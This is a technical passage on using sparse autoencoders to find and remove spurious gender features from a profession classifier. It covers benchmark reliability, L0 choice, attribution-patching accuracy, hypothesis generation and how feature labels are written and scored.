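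### Placement, architecture and size

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the professor and nurse experiment on Pythia-70M with SAEs at different places in the model. The table gives profession accuracy on the balanced set after they ablated gender features.

| SAEs used | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard, embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard, embeddings only | 86% |
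| Standard, layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard, layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Standard, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| TopK, layer 4, residual stream only | 90% |

A single standard SAE on the embeddings did almost as well as all sixteen. An embedding depends only on the token, so most of the gender signal here must come from individual words. An SAE on the embeddings could not remove a concept that only emerges from context. The TopK SAE is on the head's input layer, which contains everything the head uses, and it beat the sixteen standard SAEs on its own. It came from a sweep of SAEs with different settings, so a first attempt may not reach its 90 percent.

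When up to 50 features were ablated on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored standard ones on SCR and did best with an L0 between 20 and 100. *SAEBench* later compared seven architectures in over 200 SAEs. Standard SAEs again did badly on SCR, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on Gemma-2-2B at the usual values of L0, although they were only middling at reconstruction. Their advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, which may represent concepts like profession less robustly. No single L0 was best for every test. *SAEBench* suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, although TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400.

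Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, and their individual features are easier to describe, but they scored lower on SCR for most architectures in *SAEBench* and among Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features. A larger dictionary may divide gender among more features, so that ablating a fixed number removes less of it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 that partly fit this explanation. With ten features ablated, the SAE with 16,000 features scored 0.287 and the one with 65,000 scored 0.174. With a hundred ablated, they scored 0.347 and 0.364, too close to separate. But in *SAEBench*, larger dictionaries mostly still scored lower when more features were ablated, so the fixed number is probably not the whole explanation. For SHIFT, a larger dictionary probably also means a longer shortlist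 to read.

More recent work still uses SCR to argue for new training methods. For each feature, an SAE has an encoder vector that detects it and another vector, $v_i$, that adds it to the reconstruction. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular for many features, and they constrain the inner product of each pair to equal one. Alignment matters for ablation, which removes $v_i$ regardless of what the encoder detected. With 65,000 features, their method improved SCR on Pythia-160M at every L0. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was marginally better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was increasingly better above that. They suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective about which features it activates, but a higher L0 makes an SAE less selective, so the Gemma result suggests the opposite.

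### How far to trust SCR

Chanin's audit casts doubt on small differences like these. Chanin scored the 65,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, ablating ten features each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.008. By Chanin's calculation, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.031 before the difference could be distinguished from noise. Retraining the SAEs adds more variation. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each, a different variant scored highest for each seed with ten features ablated. In another comparison, two of four SAEs scored lower on SCR the longer they trained.

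The most troubling result comes from synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, which make it possible to measure how good a dictionary is. Chanin scored 35 trained SAEs and a perfect dictionary containing the true directions for the 4,096 most frequent features. With ten features ablated, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. The rank correlation between SCR and how closely the learned directions matched the true ones was 0.65 with ten features ablated and −0.64 with 500. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

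Part of the trouble probably comes from ablating a fixed number of features. In the synthetic tests, one or two true features make up each spurious concept, so removing ten from the perfect dictionary removes at least eight others. A person using SHIFT would stop when no gender features were left. SCR is good at detecting gross faults, though. When Chanin shuffled the directions $v_i$ of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature detected one thing and wrote another, its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero. Sparse probing, which trains a small classifier on the strengths of a few features, hardly changed, because it never uses the directions. So SCR tests something that matters for ablation. It is reasonable to trust the large gap between standard and TopK SAEs, but not a ranking of close variants.

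Even a perfectly reliable SCR score would not test the hardest part of SHIFT, which is noticing an unexpected concept while reading a shortlist of features. In SCR, the user names the spurious concept in advance and supplies labels for it, and those labels determine which features are selected. A high score means that the dictionary isolates gender, for example, well enough for someone who is already looking for it. It doesn't mean that the ablated features are readable. *SAEBench* reports that the selected features are interpretable and match the target concept, but gender and sentiment are both easy to recognise, and the test covers no concept that its designers did not anticipate.

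### How a wrong L0 mixes concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong features. Most comparisons instead treat L0 as a choice between short descriptions and accurate ones. They built toy activations from five perpendicular directions, each active 40 percent of the time, so that two were active on average. The first direction tended to be active together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four directions each gained a component of the first. When they reversed the correlation, that component was negative.

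A small calculation shows where the pull comes from. Suppose that nursing and being about a woman have perpendicular directions $n$ and $g$, and that L0 is so low that only the nursing feature can be active on a nursing token. Let $q$ be the share of all text that is about women, and $p$ the share of nursing text that is. If the SAE's constant $b$ already supplies the average amount of gender, what remains on a nursing token is $n + yg$, where $y$ is $1-q$ for a woman and $-q$ for a man. Now tilt the nursing feature by an angle $\theta$ from $n$ towards $g$. It rebuilds $(\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)^2$ of the activation's squared length. On average over nursing tokens, this is largest when

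$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{1-\mathbb{E}[y^2]}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y] = p - q.$$

The feature stays pure only if $p = q$, that is, if nursing and gender are independent. If half of all text and 90 percent of nursing text is about women, the best tilt is about 23 degrees towards "woman". If the nursing figure were 10 percent, the best tilt would be about 23 degrees in the opposite direction. If two features could be active at once, a pure pair could reconstruct every such token exactly, and there would be no reason to tilt.

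This undermines SHIFT even if the person judges every feature sensibly. On these tokens the gender feature isn't active, so ablating it removes nothing, and the head can still use the gender information in the activation. Ablating the tilted nursing feature would remove information about profession as well as gender. The fault would also be hard to see because, although the feature would be most active on texts about female nurses, nine in ten nursing texts are about women anyway.

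Good reconstruction does not rule out mixing either. In a larger toy model with 50 directions and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5. The trained one, with badly mixed features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have selected the wrong features. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but it left many features intact, while too low an L0 affected every feature. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when the L0 was lowered during training, but one that started too low did not fully recover.

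The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions in the dictionary. Mixed features share components, which makes their directions more similar. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at about 200. They found that public SAEs often have an L0 below 100. The sparse probing result deserves less weight because Chanin's shuffling test showed that sparse probing can't detect bad directions, and because SCR scores were better at lower L0 values. The similarity measure is calculated from the directions, but its minimum was sometimes broad, and they recommend it more for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one. An L0 between 100 and 200 seems a sensible place to start, and it is safer to go too high than too low.

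### Which correlation counts

Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the ambiguous set, but an SAE could still keep them apart, because $p$ and $q$ are frequencies in the text that the SAE trained on. Marks and colleagues used general text, which should contain male nurses and female professors. The features depend on how strongly nursing and gender are correlated in that text. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, since women are a small minority of surgeons in web biographies, but it is far from perfect.

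Training an SAE only on the ambiguous biographies would be riskier. If two concepts are always active together, one feature can reconstruct both and use less of the L0 than two features would, so training doesn't push the SAE to separate them even when L0 is well chosen. Because an SAE works on individual tokens, it could still learn separate features for "she" and "nurse" near the embeddings. In later layers, where a token's activation also carries information about the surrounding text, the two concepts would be active together more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 in their language-model experiments but kept the training text fixed, so the claim about concepts that are always active together rests on the toy models.

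The classifier's training data also matter because they determine what the head uses. A nursing feature that partly encodes gender does no harm if the head ignores gender. But a head trained on the ambiguous set is likely to use both nursing and gender, so a moderate correlation between them in the SAE's training text can become a serious problem for this classifier.

### Using a public dictionary or training one

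Public dictionaries thus have the advantage of being trained on general text, and using one also saves the compute needed to train a new one. Marks and colleagues call training the SAEs the main bottleneck in applying their methods to larger models. They used two billion tokens, but fewer may be enough. Karvonen and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens and reached 85 percent of the final SCR score, on average, after the first 20 million. For a model as small as Pythia-70M, training several SAEs with different settings is feasible. Gemma Scope already covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of up to a million features at three of them. A classifier built on a fine-tuned language model may have no public dictionary that fits.

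Someone applying SHIFT to a real problem cannot choose among these dictionaries by their SCR scores on that task, because computing the scores requires the balanced set, which they would not have. Published scores for other professions or product categories are only a rough substitute, but they are good enough to identify a very poor dictionary. Computing the similarity between directions requires several SAEs that differ in L0, but no labels or classification data.

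## Finding the features a classifier uses

The sixteen SAEs on Pythia-70M gave Marks and colleagues about 524,000 candidate features, and they read 67 of them. The method that picks the 67 therefore determines which concepts a person could notice. It can rank features by how much the classifier's output would change without them, or by how well they predict the labels. On the ambiguous set, both rankings would put "she" near the top, but only the first measures a feature's effect on the classifier.

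### The effect of removing one feature

Marks and colleagues measure importance by the indirect effect, a term from the study of causation. Let $m$ be a number calculated from a network's output, and let $a$ be some quantity inside the network. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x,x') = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a=a')\big) - m(x).$$

The first term means running the network on $x$ while overwriting $a$ with $a'$, the value it takes on $x'$. In the paper's example, $x$ is "The teacher", $x'$ is "The teachers", and $m$ is how strongly a language model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. If overwriting one neuron with its value on "The teachers" raises $m$ a lot, that neuron matters for choosing the verb.

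Biographies don't come in matched pairs, so for the classifier they set the feature's strength to zero instead:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;f_i;x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i=0)\big) - m(x).$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's loss, so a positive effect means that the classifier does worse on that biography without the feature.

An exact measurement takes one run of the model for each active feature on each token. Inactive features need no run because their strength is already zero. The average L0 values of the sixteen dictionaries add up to about 1,550 active features per token, so a biography of 80 tokens would need about 124,000 runs.

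This score also doesn't quite match what SHIFT later does. The score adds up a feature's effects at each token separately, while SHIFT removes the feature from all tokens at once. If a biography contains "she" five times, removing the feature from any one of them may change little because it remains on the other four. The five separate effects can then add up to much less than the effect of removing the feature from all five at once.

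### Estimating every effect at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. Attribution patching uses the gradient of $m$, its slope with respect to each internal quantity, and assumes that the slope stays constant while the feature's strength drops to zero:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = -f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = -f_i(x)\,(\nabla_x m \cdot v_i).$$

The last expression holds because raising $f_i$ by one unit moves the activation $x$ by $v_i$. A backward pass, which runs from output to input, gives $\nabla_x m$ at every layer, so one forward and one backward pass are enough for all 524,000 features. Matched pairs need a second forward pass. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used two forward passes and one backward pass and outperformed the existing automated methods for finding the parts of a network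 responsible for a task.

The reconstruction error equals $x$ minus the rebuilt activation. If the software recalculates it whenever a feature's strength changes, the error cancels the change and every gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error fixed in this calculation.

Attribution patching uses a constant slope for the loss, which is inaccurate when the classifier is confident. Suppose the head's output for a nurse's biography is 6, and a "she" feature contributes 5 of that. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-6}) \approx 0.002$. Removing the feature would lower the output to 1 and raise the loss to 0.313, a true effect of about 0.311. But the slope at an output of 6 is only 0.0025 per unit, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $5 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.012$, about a twenty-fifth of the true value. This may happen often on the ambiguous set, where the original Pythia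 classifier was about 99 percent accurate.

Integrated gradients deal with this by taking the slope at several points between zero and the feature's full strength, then averaging:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = -f_i(x)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{f_i=\frac{k}{N}f_i(x)}.$$

Marks and colleagues use $N=10$. In the example this gives 0.38, which is somewhat too high because the ten points include zero, where the slope is steepest, and stop short of full strength. It is still far closer to the true value than 0.012. The method needs more computation, however. Features that don't influence one another can share a pass, but features in early layers influence those in later ones, so the number of passes grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the network. Ten steps for each of sixteen dictionaries require at most 160 forward and backward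 passes per batch, compared with one for attribution patching.

They compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences from their subject-verb agreement task. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their experiments. Underestimating early-layer effects would have been a problem for the biographies, because ten of the 55 features that SHIFT removed come straight after the embeddings. However, there is no equivalent check for the classifier.

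Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, have since worked out where the error comes from. If $\delta$ is the change to an internal quantity and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, then

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how everything downstream responds to the change. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component itself, which was nearly uncorrelated with the downstream curvature ($r = 0.04$). In the example with "she", all the curvature is in the final loss.

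They measured errors on the five most influential components as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two names comes next, attribution patching was off by 18.1 percent and ten-step integrated gradients by 3.3 percent. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the errors were 51.7 and 40.6 percent, so extra steps don't always make the estimate accurate. These results are for attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and neurons. An SAE's encoder adds another source of curvature, and they leave measuring its size to future work.

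The quadratic term takes little compute and can be used to detect unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide it by the estimate and flag a component when the ratio exceeds 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this caught 89 percent of the estimates with errors above half the true effect, but 64 percent of the flags were false alarms. In the example with "she", the ratio is about 2.5, so this test would flag the feature. However, adding the term only raises the estimate from 0.012 to 0.043, so a correction in several steps would be necessary.

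The usual gradient estimate of how one feature affects another has a different problem, which is that it ignores changes in which features the next layer's SAE selects. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models. This changed the next SAE's selection in 74 to 89 percent of cases. On one Pythia-70M pair, the gradient estimate had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Repeating the selection with the predicted values cut the error to 0.121.

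I would not expect this to have distorted the SHIFT shortlist much.

Marks and colleagues let the gradient pass through the later SAEs, so a feature's score doesn't depend on which features those SAEs select. Their SAEs also use ReLU, which sets no limit on the number of active features. When Li wrote the more accurate feature strengths back into the model, those strengths predicted its output less accurately than the ordinary estimate did.

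### An exact score at the head's own layer

If the SAE sits on the layer that the head reads, nobody needs to estimate anything. Substituting the SAE's decomposition into the head's formula gives

$$w\cdot\bar{x} + c = \sum_i \bar{f}_i\,(w\cdot v_i) + w\cdot b + w\cdot\bar{\epsilon} + c,$$

where the bars stand for averages over a biography's tokens. Ablating feature $i$ lowers the output by exactly $\bar{f}_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$. Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a score by comparing the two classes:

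$$I_a = (d_a \cdot P)(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}).$$

In their notation, $d_a$ is the feature's direction ($v_i$ above) and $P$ contains the head's weights ($w$ above). The other two symbols are the feature's mean strength on texts in the target class and on the remaining texts. The table shows the calculation for some invented features, with a head that predicts "nurse" when its score is positive.

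| Feature | $d_a \cdot P$ | Mean strength, nurses | Mean strength, professors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she/her" | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.125 |
| "he/his" | −1.4 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.050 |
| "hospital" | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.576 |
| Punctuation | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.030 |
| Maiden names | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

The punctuation feature shows why the subtraction is needed. It adds $3.0 \times 0.90 = 2.7$ to the classifier's output for a typical nurse, more than twice the 1.2 that "she/her" adds, so ranking features by contribution alone would put it first. But it also adds 2.67 to the output for a typical professor, so the difference between the classes is only 0.03. The "he/his" feature scores high because it pushes the output down and is active mostly on professors. A negative score would mean the feature pushes the output the wrong way for the class in which it is more active.

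Removing a feature with a low score can still cause errors. Ablating punctuation would lower every output by about 2.7, and the classifier would label many nurses as professors until somebody retrained the head or adjusted its constant. The start-of-text features that Marks and colleagues set aside on Gemma are probably of this kind. A language model reads from left to right, so its activation on the first token is the same whatever follows. Features active only on that token therefore have nearly the same mean strength in both classes, apart from differences in text length, and this score would have put them at the bottom of the list automatically.

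The formula is exact only for an SAE on the head's layer. For SAEs in earlier layers, Karvonen and colleagues use attribution patching instead.

### Features that predict the label

It is also possible to make a shortlist without any classifier. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present HypotheSAEs, a method for finding out what distinguishes, say, popular headlines from unpopular ones. They train an SAE on text embeddings, in this case vectors that a general-purpose OpenAI model computes for whole texts. Then they run a regression that predicts the label from the features:

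$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1.$$

Each row of $Z$ contains one text's feature strengths, and $y$ contains the labels. The L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, makes most coefficients exactly zero. They adjust $\lambda$ until the number of features with nonzero coefficients equals the number of hypotheses they want. For yes-or-no labels, they use logistic regression with the same penalty.

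A language model then describes each chosen feature in words, and the description becomes the hypothesis. A feature may predict the label well while its description does not, so Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. Let $S$ be the difference in the average label between texts with and without some property. For a feature $Z$ that is either active or not, a description $\hat{Z}$, and labels between 0 and 1,

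$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\Pr[Z=0])}.$$

Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. For example, a feature might separate the labels by 0.40 and have a description with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8. If 95 percent of texts lack the feature and 95 percent don't fit the description, the description's separation can be lower than the feature's by at most $0.2/0.95 \approx 0.21$, so the description separates the labels by at least 0.19.

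They tested the method on Yelp restaurant reviews, speeches in the US Congress and pairs of headlines, with twenty hypotheses for each dataset. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each description, and a regression checked whether the marks still predicted the label. To account for the twenty tests, they used the Bonferroni correction, which lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three rival methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. The dictionaries were small, with at most 4,096 features, and the run on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

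The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Speeches with it were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican. The phrase probably reflects which party was running Congress. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both houses, and the majority party handles most procedural business. The finding is sound for these speeches, but it doesn't show whether any particular classifier trained on them would rely on the phrase.

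A feature that predicts the label is a hypothesis about the data, and only an intervention shows that the classifier uses it. In the table of invented features, the maiden-name feature is thirty times as active on nurses as on professors, so a regression might well select it. But the classifier's head gives it no weight, so ablating it would not change the classifier's predictions. BERT and RoBERTa learned different cues from the same sentence pairs, so even a perfect description of the data could not have described what both models learned.

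Peng and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, and Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, say explicitly that they interpret data. They pass texts through a "reader" model with an SAE, whichever model or person wrote them, and look for features that appear in a larger share of one collection than of another. They also show how a finding about data can lead to one about a model. In the data used to train Tulu-3, a language model, they found a spurious correlation between specially formatted maths prompts and the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the correlation, because prompts in that format trigger the phrase in its answers.

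A list made by regression with an L1 penalty tends to include only one of several near-duplicate features. That suits Movva and colleagues, who want distinct findings, but it is another drawback for SHIFT, which has to remove the near-duplicates too. Any that the list leaves out would stay in the classifier.

### Coincidences and confounders

Someone who tests 32,768 features against a label at the 5 percent level should expect about 1,600 to pass by luck, even if none is related to it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such false discoveries with Model-X knockoffs, artificial features that serve as a control group. Each knockoff imitates a real feature's correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. A penalised regression includes the real features and the knockoffs side by side, and each real feature receives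 the statistic

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

its own coefficient minus its knockoff's, both in absolute value. For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ therefore indicates how many above $t$ got there by luck. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t),$$

where $N_-(t)$ is the number of features at or below $-t$, $N_+(t)$ is the number at or above $t$, and $q$ is the share of false discoveries the user will accept on average.

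With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M as predictors of sentiment in film reviews. The formula implies that no more than 11 features lay equally far below zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a feature can fail a test for lack of data. The guarantee also assumes that the feature strengths are roughly Gaussian, which is doubtful because they are mostly zero and never negative. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average strength out of 32,768, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. Even so, one of the strongest predictors among the 129 was active on only 5 percent of the sentences.

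Even a perfect version of the knockoff method would keep gender on a shortlist for the biographies, because gender does predict the labels in the ambiguous set and so counts as a true discovery. The method also tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If one pronoun feature identified every nurse in the ambiguous set, no other feature could add anything, and "hospital" would count as irrelevant.

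A classifier can also use a feature that differs between the classes only by chance. Suppose the nurses in a small training set happen to mention gardening more often than the professors do, and the head learns to use it. Gardening would be a false discovery about nurses, but a person using SHIFT would still want it on the list because the classifier uses it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise combines hypotheses from SAE concepts with tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses, which guard against false claims about the data.

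Other correlations are real but come from a third factor. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of national parks. Talk of parks predicts a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, though the parks themselves are not a partisan issue. If researchers can name such a factor, or covariate, they can look for features that predict the label among texts that share it. Xu and colleagues build this into the regression step of HypotheSAEs by subtracting group averages:

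$$\tilde{z}_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar{z}_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}^{(g_i)}.$$

Here $z_{i,m}$ is the strength of feature $m$ on text $i$, and $g_i$ is the group that the text belongs to. The adjusted regression also gives texts from rare groups more weight. It was tested on two collections of bill summaries with known differences, where the topics of interest were made rare in one collection. At the most extreme imbalance, ordinary regression recovered the differences with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.230, and the adjusted version reached 0.534. The adjustment assumes that a feature points in the same direction in every group. When the direction reversed, only a different version, which multiplies features by covariates, found the differences.

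Conditioning on gender fails on the ambiguous set of biographies, where every man is a professor (label 0) and every woman is a nurse (label 1). The average label is 0 for men and 1 for women, so subtracting the averages turns every label into zero and leaves nothing to predict. The method needs some male nurses or female professors, as the usual remedies do. It could still help with a covariate that varies within each class, such as the website a biography came from.

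### What the cutoff hides

A ranking of features needs a cutoff. Marks and colleagues set theirs at an average effect of 0.1 for the Pythia classifier. For their agreement experiments, they chose cutoffs by hand to keep the number of features to annotate manageable. Karvonen and colleagues instead keep a fixed number of features. They needed more features for larger models, and they call the best number an open problem.

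Selecting features by their average effect over all biographies favours those that matter a little everywhere. Suppose that ablating one feature adds 0.11 to the loss on every biography, while ablating another adds 2.0 but only on the 2 percent of biographies where it is active. The second feature averages 0.04, which is below the 0.1 cutoff, so nobody will inspect it, although it may decide the outcome for the people it concerns. The cutoff can also miss a concept that is split across many features. Thirty features with an effect of 0.05 each would all be excluded, although their effects add up to 1.5.

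Errors in the estimates do the most harm near the cutoff. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head in GPT-2 that ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a list of the top twenty would have left it out. Their correction moved it up to 12th.

Features wrongly included in the shortlist are easy to remove. Measuring the exact effect of each of the 67 features takes 67 runs per batch of biographies and shows which ones have no effect. These runs can't find features missing from the shortlist, but two other checks can at least show how much is missing, and neither needs a balanced set.

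At the head's layer, the exact scores of all features, plus the contribution of the reconstruction error, add up to the difference between the two classes' average outputs. The five invented features account for 2.781. If the full difference were 4.0 and the error contributed 0.3, about 0.92 would come from features that nobody had read. This remainder is a net amount, so positive and negative scores could partly cancel within it.

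For features in earlier layers, *AtP* (2024), a study of when attribution patching misses important components, suggests a statistical check. It sets aside the components with high estimates, replaces random subsets of the rest, and uses the results to bound how large any missed effect could be. For the biographies, this would mean ablating random groups of features below the cutoff. A large change in the loss would show that the list is too short. The change could come from either profession or gender features, so someone would still have to lower the cutoff and read the newly included features.

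## Naming features and judging which are spurious

A person reading a shortlist of features has to judge what each one responds to and whether the classifier should depend on that. They may correctly name a feature "women's health" and still not know whether to delete it. They may also be certain that gender is irrelevant to profession, yet keep a gender feature because it is mislabelled "nursing".

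### The evidence for a name

The judges in the SHIFT experiment relied on the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens it promotes, both of which Neuronpedia shows. The promoted tokens come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the language model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. This skips all the layers after the feature's own, so the tokens are a rougher guide to features in early layers. The passages show only where the feature is most active. A feature whose strongest passages are all about nurses may also be weakly active on thousands of passages about women in other jobs.

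When Marks and colleagues asked researchers to describe features in their own words, a common mistake was to name a subject, such as politics, and miss a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. In the biographies, an annotator might similarly describe a pronoun feature as "career histories", which sounds relevant to profession.

### Labels written by a language model

Reading features by hand is slow, so many researchers have a language model write the labels. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for classifiers that detect AI-written text. For each feature, they sampled ten documents across its range of activation strengths, including some where it was inactive. They cut each document to a snippet around the most active token and highlighted the active tokens. A language model then described the feature in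 at most 20 words.

A label's score measures how well a language model can predict the feature's activity from the label alone. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared four common scores.

| Score | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on each token | Correlation with the real strengths |
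| Detection | Picks out the passages on which the feature is active | AUC |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens are ones the feature responds to | AUC |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the label | Whether the feature's strongest passages all fit the label |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give an AUC of 0.5. Dugan and colleagues used a variant in which the model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each of 50 documents. They kept only the features whose predicted and actual rankings correlated above a threshold, such as 0.7.

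### How a wrong label gets a good score

Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably be just "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score.

They checked informally how common such labels are. For some of their features, they had language models turn the descriptions into regular expressions (text search patterns) and compared the matches with the features' real activity. About half the descriptions were practically exact, with F1 scores of at least 99.5 percent. The rest were broader than their features, to varying degrees. Regular expressions suit features for particular words or punctuation, so the check probably can't show how accurate labels are for more abstract features.

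A label can be much too broad and still get a high detection score, even when the data contain counterexamples. Suppose a feature is active on "she" only in texts about health care, but its label is just "she". If 5 percent of passages contain "she" and a tenth of those are about health care, the label fits every active passage and about 4.5 percent of the inactive ones, so its detection score is $1 - 0.045/2 \approx 0.98$. But the feature is active in only one in ten of the passages that fit the label, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Random inactive passages are too easy a test because so few of them contain "she".

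An overly broad label does the most harm when it leaves out the spurious concept. For example, a feature might be active only in nursing texts about women. If it is labeled "nursing", someone removing spurious features will keep it, and the classifier will go on using gender. If it is labeled "she", they will ablate it, and the classifier will lose a little information about profession.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that catches many of these labels. A language model writes new texts from the label, and the feature should be more active on them than on random texts. The score, called clarity, is $|2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1|$. One feature responded to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its label was "belt". New texts about belts did not activate it, so clarity was low, although the label scored well on two measures that use existing passages. In the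 example of "she", if one in ten of the new texts happened to be about health care, the AUC would be about 0.55 and clarity about 0.1.

Clarity could still fail to catch a mistaken "nursing" label, because a language model that writes about nurses may make most of them women. An annotator would have to ask for texts about male nurses, and would think to do so only after suspecting that the feature tracks gender.

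Puri and colleagues also found that many neurons in a Llama model had labels with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score had lower purity than the whole sample. Public labels for SAE features can be wrong too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature for the programming language Dart that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all. Another feature, for the word "Hates" in film titles, is labeled "third-person singular verbs".

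The scores are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly on Pythia-160M and the eight-billion-parameter Apertus. They measured reliability as the share of variation that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they drew a new random sample of active passages, reliability was about zero for simulation on both models, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the labels mattered much less, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.93 for simulation and detection. A single low score is therefore not a good reason to discard a feature.

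Dugan and colleagues also tested their labels by having a language model rewrite texts to remove only what one label described, then comparing the change in the classifier's output with the feature's calculated contribution. The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 on peer reviews, and between 0.36 and 0.62 on a more varied collection. It was higher in all six comparisons when they kept only features with a score above 0.7, so the scores are somewhat informative. The same test would be practical for a shortlist of 67 features, and it doesn't need a balanced set. If changing "she" to "he" in nurses' biographies barely affects the output, but the feature labelled "she" has a high attribution score, the label is probably wrong.

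### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading when most features get the same verdict. In the SHIFT experiment, the judges rejected 43 of the 46 Gemma features. Someone who rejected all 46 without looking would agree with them 93 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each judge assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own proportion of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge who rejects everything, because $p_o$ and $p_e$ are then both 43/46.

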